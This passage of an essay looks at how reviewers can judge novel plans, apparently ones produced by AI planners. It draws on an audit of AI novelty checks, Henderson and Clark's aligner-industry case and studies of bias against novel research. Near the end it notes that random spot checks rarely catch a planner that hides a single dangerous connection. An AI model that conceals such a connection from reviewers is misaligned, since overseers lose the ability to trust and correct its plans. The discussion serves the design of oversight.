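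Even ClaimNov was poor at identifying precedents. It identified the added paper for only 25 of the 100 hybrids, while a simple word search ranked that paper first for 74. Another test used 160 proposals based on real papers whose peer reviewers had pointed to a specific earlier work. No check identified that work more than 47% of the time, even though it was on a list of only about 20 papers.

The audit covers only AI research, and the same AI model wrote most of the test proposals and judged them. The error rates also depend on the set-up. The filter by Si and colleagues rejected 96% of new ideas in the audit, but a filter from the same project discarded only about 1% of proposals in the system Gupta and Pruthi used, which had an older judging model and an open search.

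The audit also did not test the harder problem of finding a copy's source, because the source was always on the list. Suppose 240 of 1,000 proposals are copies. At its measured rates, ClaimNov would reject 232 of the copies and 11 of the other 760 proposals. But if the search found the source for only 60% of the copies, nearly 100 copies would pass as new.

### Firms that knew every part

Several manufacturers lost their lead in an industry they understood well after mistaking a competitor's new design for an old one. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they work together. For example, a portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan, but its smaller size changes how the motor's size, the blade's dimensions and the housing's weight affect one another. The paper calls this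 kind of change an architectural innovation, which corresponds closely to a new combination of known parts.

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied the makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. They collected data on every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. The basic components stayed the same throughout, but their arrangement changed four times, and each time a new firm took the lead.

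| Generation of machine | Leading firm's share of sales | Share of an earlier leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

These are shares of all sales up to 1986, when the second stepper was still new. The older firms had usually invested heavily in the next generation of machines.

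Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. A contact aligner presses the mask against the wafer, which can damage the mask and contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a small gap between the two.

Contact aligners and proximity aligners both have a mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, it only separates them while the machine lines them up, so its accuracy hardly matters. In a proximity aligner, the gap must be exact and even while the light is on, which depends on how the mechanism fits together with the rest of the machine.

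Kasper slightly modified its old mechanism and in 1973 sold the first contact aligner that could also work in proximity mode. The proximity mode performed badly and was rarely used. When customers complained about its accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their wafer processing, which had been the main cause of trouble with contact aligners.

Then Canon brought out a much better proximity aligner. A team at Kasper examined it and called it "merely a copy" of Kasper's own machine. The team had judged it by the criteria that mattered for contact aligners, so it overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

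Kasper's engineers were examining known components and had a strong commercial reason to look closely, but they still mistook a new design for an old one. GCA also called Nikon's stepper a copy at first. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how each component of the stepper would improve, but not how much the improvements would help one another.

Henderson and Clark attribute this to how firms organise their knowledge. Once an industry settles on a design, a firm sets up a group for each main component. The groups learn which facts about one another's work matter and stop paying attention to the rest. This saves time until a new design makes some of the ignored facts important. By then the firm's knowledge of how the parts fit together has become habit, and nobody examines it.

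Henderson and Clark chose the industry partly because it had several such failures, so this evidence can't show how often they happen. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of top management. Canon's aligner needed a more accurate gap mechanism as well as a new arrangement, so the change was partly to a component.

Their example from the car industry has the same pattern, though. In the 1970s one manufacturer used its traditional methods to design an engine hood from a new steel that allowed thinner panels. In tests the hood vibrated with the engine. The engineers, whose long experience was only with heavier hoods, then realised that nobody quite knew why the traditional methods had worked with the old steel.

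### Counting the pairs nobody has seen

A plan with 20 components has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs that might interact. Suppose a specialist has seen every pair of components within their own field together, but no pair that spans two fields.

| Fields in the plan | Components from each | Pairs within a field | Pairs across fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 190 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 150 |
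| 10 | 2 | 10 | 180 |

If the plan draws equally on two fields, one specialist from each will together recognise all 20 components but only 90 of the 190 pairs. Adding more specialists in either field doesn't help, because none of them has seen the other 100 pairs. If each unfamiliar pair independently had a 1% chance of containing a serious fault, the plan would have a 63% chance of having at least one such fault. With four fields, the chance would be 78%. The 1% is illustrative, and the calculation leaves out faults that arise only when three components are combined. With two fields, 900 of the 1,140 possible sets of three include components from both.

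Most pairs of steps in a real plan don't interact. If each step only passes its result to the next, a plan of 20 steps has 19 connections to check. A planner could make its plans much easier to review by limiting how the parts affect one another. The reviewer would still have to confirm that no other connections exist. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, depended on cells that had no wired path to the output.

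The count can also overstate how useful experience is, because a reviewer's experience with a pair of parts is reliable only under conditions like those in which they saw the parts together. Kasper had seen its gap mechanism work with every other part of the aligner, but only in a machine where the mechanism's accuracy hardly mattered.

### How experts score new combinations

Reviewers who can't tell whether a new combination will work may give it a low score. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 proposals for research on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned proposals for likely impact, from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

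A librarian described each proposal with keywords from a standard medical list. A proposal's novelty score was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers. Since every keyword was already on the list, this score measures new combinations of known subjects and can't detect a new component.

More novel proposals received lower scores. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* reports that the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the applicants' publications and other features. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this difference. Among the less novel proposals, scores rose slightly with novelty.

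Reviewers whose own work was closer to a proposal's subject gave lower scores overall, by up to about one point, perhaps because they noticed more problems. But they penalised novelty about as much as reviewers whose work was less related.

The low scores may have been partly right, since highly novel proposals may be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule this out, because they could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, and they had no measure of each proposal's actual quality. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the study, found that doubts about feasibility could account for only a minority of the penalty for novelty.

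Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, so a panel that agrees about an unusual plan may have just as little relevant experience as one that disagrees about it.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed what happened to novel papers after publication. They examined the research articles from 2001 in Web of Science, a large citation database. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more if the two journals were rarely cited alongside the same other journals. About 11% of the papers were novel, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary with the same title.

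One of these papers explained how valproic acid, an old drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, works. Peter Klein and his colleagues connected research on the drug with research on an enzyme that helps to switch genes off, and other researchers then began to study the drug as a cancer treatment. The paper cited 42 journals, and only nine of the 861 pairs they form were new. A reviewer could have recognised almost everything in the paper and still missed its point by overlooking the connection between the drug and the enzyme.

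Citation counts had a 15% wider spread among highly novel papers than among comparable papers. According to Social Science Space, highly novel papers also had 40% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about a 1.4% chance, so very few of them reached that level.

Recognition also came late. According to a summary on the economics site VoxEU, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited during their first three years, and more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain an advantage. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was 18% lower, according to LSE Blogs' *Bias against novelty in science*. Their extra citations came from outside their own field.

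Citations measure attention rather than quality. Wang and colleagues also counted a new pair of journals only if a later paper cited the pair again within three years. This excludes combinations that nobody took up, so it may make novel papers look more successful, although Wang and colleagues report checking their results against other choices. Even so, if specialists need several years to recognise which new combinations are valuable, a reviewer who has to judge a plan before it runs will often be wrong. Approving every unusual plan wouldn't solve this, because most novel papers never became highly cited.

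### What explanation can add

Nobody explained Canon's machine to Kasper's engineers, but a planner could explain its plan to reviewers by naming the precedents, listing the new connections and saying why each should work. The comparisons in ClaimNov improved an AI judge's decisions, grandmasters may have learned some new concepts from AlphaZero's solutions, and an expert quickly accepted OpenAI's proof on unit distances.

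A planner that explains its plan has to identify and report the sources of its ideas. In informal trials, Gupta and Pruthi found that language models asked for citations mostly gave a few well-known papers. Newer systems that can search should do better, but specialists still had to do the work of tracing the key steps of one of OpenAI's 2026 results to earlier papers.

Kasper's engineers needed to know what had changed, namely that the gap now mattered during exposure. A list of precedents would not have been enough, because the precedent was their own machine. They also needed a test that could prove them wrong. Their customers' complaints were consistent with both a poor gap mechanism and poor wafer processing, but measuring the gap directly could have distinguished the two. A good explanation of a new combination would cover which old experience no longer applies and what a reviewer could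 measure to check.

Reviewers then need time to use the explanation. At 15 minutes each, the 100 unfamiliar pairs in the two-field plan take 25 hours to review. If the planner identifies only ten pairs as important, checking those takes two and a half hours, but the reviewers must rely on the planner to have chosen the right ten.

Reviewers could also check 20 of the other 90 pairs at random, which would take another five hours. If the planner has left out five important pairs, they have a 72% chance of finding at least one. If it has left out only one, the chance is 22%. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching a planner that carelessly omits several pairs than one that hides a single dangerous connection. Reviewing ten such plans a day would take about 75 hours, or nine or ten people working full time.

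The choice of reviewers also matters. GCA eventually recognised the threat from Nikon's stepper, but it had organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the components worked together. A review panel with one specialist for each part of a plan has the same weakness. Some members would need to work together on the connections between fields, and Henderson and Clark found that experienced firms needed considerable time and money to learn a new arrangement.

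Boudreau and colleagues doubt that averaging more opinions would remove a bias that most reviewers share. They suggest coaching reviewers about the limits of their judgement and giving them a measure of each proposal's novelty. A planner or a separate program could measure this by marking the pairs of components that have never appeared together. Reviewers would then know which combinations are outside their experience, but not whether the plan is safe.

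When a trial is cheap and harmless, reviewers can use it to find faults that no explanation mentions. The car manufacturer discovered the hood's vibration through testing, before anyone understood its cause.
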